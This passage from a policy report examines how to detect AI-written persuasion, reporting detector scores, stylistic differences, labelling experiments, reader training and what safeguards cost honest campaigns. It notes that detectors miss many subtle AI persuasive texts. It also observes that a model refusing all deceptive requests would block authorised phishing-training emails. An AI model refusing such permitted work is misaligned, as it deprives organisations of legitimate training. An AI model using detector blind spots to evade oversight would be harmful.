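F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table averages the four detectors' scores on English texts.

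| Persuasive texts | News articles | Diplomats' posts on X | Change My View posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| AI paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| AI, more subtle | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| AI, more intense | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| AI, from a summary | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Persuasion was easiest to detect when the model wrote freely, with detection scores about 10 percent higher than for human writing. When the persuasion was subtle, scores fell by about 20 percent on average. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Scores also varied by detector. On subtle news texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.65, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.40, which implies that it missed more than half of them.

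These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every text persuasive would have an F1 of 0.67, with perfect recall and a precision of one half. The detectors scored no higher than that on most of the Change My View posts, or on subtle texts from any source. The forum may be especially hard because even its "non-persuasive" posts are usually attempts to change someone's mind. All four detectors are old, and current models would probably do better.

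A bigger problem is that the detectors classified texts by whether they were persuasive, not by whether an AI wrote them or whether they were honest. Even a perfect detector would flag a charity's appeal and the nutritionist's advice to keep a calorie log, as well as a deceptive message about chemtrails.

Half of the texts in the benchmark were persuasive, but covert propaganda is presumably a tiny share of what people post. Suppose that 1 percent of a million posts belong to covert campaigns, and that a detector catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 8,000 posts correctly and 99,000 by mistake. Removing every flagged post would harm ordinary users far more than the campaigns.

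Modzelewski and colleagues also compared the style of human and AI persuasion, using 196 features of language. AI texts had a wider variety of content words, repeated themselves less and used fewer words such as articles and pronouns. The researchers measured each difference with a paired version of Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the AI text and its human original / standard deviation of those differences

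GPT-4.1 Mini used more varied content words than the human originals, with an effect size (d) of 0.82 for paraphrases and 1.41 for texts written from a summary. If the differences follow a bell curve, the AI version was more varied in about 79 percent of pairs for paraphrases and 92 percent for texts written from a summary. The pattern is strong, but a platform has no human original to compare a post with. The style is also that of four particular models, and newer ones may write differently.

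A platform would probably do better to look for signs such as duplicated articles and invented experts than to concentrate on style and persuasiveness. Investigators found these signs in the campaigns described earlier, and the signs point directly to deception, however well the text is written.

### Telling readers that they are talking to an AI

In conversations, people can become less careful once they know an AI is involved, although labels are meant to make them more careful. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting position.

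People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with something they think can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than a person, and many thought it had no real opinions or a fixed position. Arguing back is one way people defend their views, so those who did it less were easier to persuade.

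The study compared being told "AI" with being told "human". In practice, a label would be added where people are now told nothing, and it would change less if they already suspect an AI. Few people have strong feelings about the subjects used, whereas someone who cares about abortion may argue whichever label they see. Readers also can't argue aloud with a leaflet, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to single messages. Matz and colleagues found that telling people about AI made no significant difference to their ratings of personalised advertisements.

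Labels may still reduce a campaign's total effect by putting people off. Uuk summarises comments made to POLITICO by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. In the formula for a campaign's reach, a label could therefore lower the share of people who read the message and raise the share of readers who shift. As an invented example, if a label cut readership by 30 percent and made the message 20 percent more persuasive, the total effect would fall by 16 percent (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). If it cut readership by only 10 percent, with the same gain in persuasiveness, the total effect would rise by 8 percent. A trial of labels therefore needs to measure both readership and persuasiveness.

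There are good reasons to require labels even if they don't protect people from persuasion. People have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, and labels make it harder for one operator to pose as many people. But a reader can't tell from the label "written by AI" whether an expert cited in the message exists. A label that named the sponsor and linked to the evidence would be more useful for answering critical questions.

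### Teaching readers to ask critical questions

Teaching readers critical questions is an obvious way to reduce the risk, because the same six apply to every argument from expert opinion. When a message says that a football star recommends a diet, readers can ask whether football is the right field, and the message alone is enough to raise the doubt. But they would have to search to find out whether Dr Marsh exists, who pays her and whether other cardiologists agree, and few people will do that for a text message. Training should therefore work better against experts from the wrong field than against invented ones.

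Psychologists have tested a related kind of training called inoculation, in which a short lesson or video explains a manipulation technique before people come across it. The training tends to make people better at recognising the technique, but the benefit tends to fade without reminders. Recognising a technique in a test is also easier than noticing it while scrolling on a phone.

Training could also make people more suspicious of all messages, sound or unsound. Suppose people believe 70 percent of sound messages and 40 percent of unsound ones before a course, and 60 and 30 percent afterwards. They fall for fewer bad arguments, but they are no better at telling sound messages from unsound ones, and some of the advice they now reject would have helped them. Training succeeds if the gap between the two percentages grows, so a fair test needs both kinds of message.

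Software could help readers check a message by showing suitable critical questions next to it. Existing systems can generate such questions, but only about two thirds of the winning system's questions were useful. Readers may soon stop reading the questions if about a third are pointless. The software would help more if it could also look up the answers, such as whether the named expert works where the message claims.

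### What the safeguards cost honest campaigns

Scheme-based messages were developed mainly for purposes that most people would support, such as healthier eating and safer email. These uses are easiest to defend when readers already share the goal. Someone who wants lower blood pressure loses nothing from a true and well-argued reminder, and nobody wants their password stolen. The effects are likely to be small, but the messages are cheap to write. At $10 per million tokens, a different 500-token message for each of a million people would cost $5,000. If 500 of them changed their minds, that would be $10 per person, not counting checking and delivery.

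The safeguards affect such a campaign very unevenly.

| Safeguard | Likely burden on health or email security messages |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on bulk campaign messages | None, unless the messages support a candidate, party or ballot measure |
| OpenAI's limits on profiling people by personal traits | May prevent tailoring to personality |
| Instructions to be accurate | Very little |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Very little for honest messages |
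| EU label for text on matters of public interest | A label, or human review of what the campaign publishes |
| Watermarks | Almost none, and many messages are too short to need one |
| Software that flags persuasive text | Could be serious, because the messages are meant to persuade |

ArguMessage would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people, and a template is such a rule. A health service that switched to a language model would take on duties under the Act and would also need to do more checking.

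The duty to label may be the most noticeable of these for a health service. To publish advice without a label, the service would need real human review and somebody to take editorial responsibility. It could reduce the amount of review by publishing fewer versions of each message, and the research on tailoring suggests that it would lose little.

Many organisations train their staff by sending them imitation phishing emails. A model that refuses all deceptive requests will refuse to write these, and a detector that works well will block them. To get an exception, a company would need to prove its identity and limit the emails to its own staff, to show that the exercise was authorised. Allowing exceptions makes the safeguard more complicated to run, but a total ban would take away training that protects people from real phishing.
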